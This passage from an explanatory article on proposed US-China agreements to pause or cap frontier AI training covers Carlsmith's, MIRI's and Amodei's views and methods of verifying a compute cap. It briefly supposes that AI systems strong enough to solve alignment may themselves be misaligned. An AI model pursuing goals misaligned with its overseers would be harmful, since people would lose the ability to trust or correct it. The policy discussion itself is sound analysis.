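A total ban could also prevent the safety research it is meant to buy time for. Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers too few and too slow for the harder versions of the problem, so he wants AI systems to do much of the work. Those systems would need a lot of computing power, which an agreement would have to provide for. The draft lets the technical body approve exceptions for safety evaluations, even above the cap, and researchers could still study existing models. But Scher and colleagues consider relying on AI to solve alignment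 quickly "an irresponsible gamble". Models weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem, and stronger ones may be misaligned.

### Too much or too little

In January 2026, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that building powerful AI takes little more than the right data and enough computation. If democracies stopped, he argued, authoritarian states would continue because of AI's economic and military value, and he saw no way to make them stop. He considered a pause observed only by democracies both impractical and undesirable.

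By September he had moved some way towards an agreement, making an understanding with authoritarian governments the last step of his plan. In 2024 he had favoured a different order, as Carlsmith describes it. A coalition of democracies would first gain a clear lead by restricting its rivals' access to chips, then use its military advantage and a share of AI's benefits to persuade other countries to join. That approach doesn't depend on trusting China at the start, but it gives China a strong reason to race or to sabotage the coalition's projects.

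The draft partly answers Amodei's point about enforcement. Even a simple recipe is hard to use without tens of thousands of chips, and governments can find that many chips. His objection is stronger against a ban lasting decades, because better methods may make the chips unnecessary in that time. It also matters whether both governments take the danger seriously, because in the stag-hunt example a side that denies the risk never has a reason to wait.

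MIRI holds that only a halt would be sufficient. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable and that nobody knows how to align superintelligence, including the regulators who would have to approve it under a milder policy. They oppose waiting until the danger is clearer because the decisive model might already exist by then and chips would be more widespread. In their view, a pause of around five years might substantially reduce the risk but might not be enough. They suggest lifting the restrictions only when alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and agree that their methods work.

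Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two leading figures at MIRI, would use the time to make human researchers more intelligent so that they could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most ways of doing this to take more than a decade. He doubts that governments could sustain a ban for that long, which is one reason he opposes abandoning technical safety research to campaign for a ban. He also thinks that demanding near-certainty before lifting a pause can be a mistake, because people face other dangers while they wait. The disagreement is largely about how long an agreement could last and how quickly safety research would advance under it. An imperfect agreement may be sufficient if alignment takes five years, but would only postpone the danger if it takes thirty.

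### How near an agreement is

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but the measures they have announced do not limit training. After a summit between President Trump and President Xi, Washington announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement, a day later, used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

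Scher and colleagues sketch six stages from the present to safe superintelligence. In the first, the two governments make joint declarations and start to track chips. In the second, they set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information on data centres and notify each other before very large training runs. In the third, they negotiate the limits and test them, and in the fourth they bring them into force. The last two are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence. An incident channel belongs to the second stage, but the exchange of information and the advance notices would be more useful for verifying a cap later.

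Verification methods were immature when the draft appeared in November 2025. The draft cites a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that it would take two to five years to develop chips with built-in controls secure enough to resist a government trying to cheat in secret. It reports no significant progress since then and treats the estimate as still applicable. Less secure versions might be ready within months, and adding controls to existing chips might take one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site.

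A simpler and promising method is for inspectors to require slow network cables between chips. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so a company could still serve its customers but couldn't use the same chips for a large training run. This depends on the training methods of 2025, and someone might find a way to train over slow connections. That is another reason the draft would restrict research on spreading training across many sites.

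Negotiating a cap may take longer than developing transformative AI. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. If an AI treaty took nine years from the announcement of the AI dialogue, it would be signed in 2035, three years after AI does 99% of AI research in the median run of Kwa's model. Carlsmith thinks political will could change drastically as AI affects more people's lives. Governments could then act much faster if they already had a draft treaty and tested inspection methods, but they would have to prepare both before most voters were asking for a cap.
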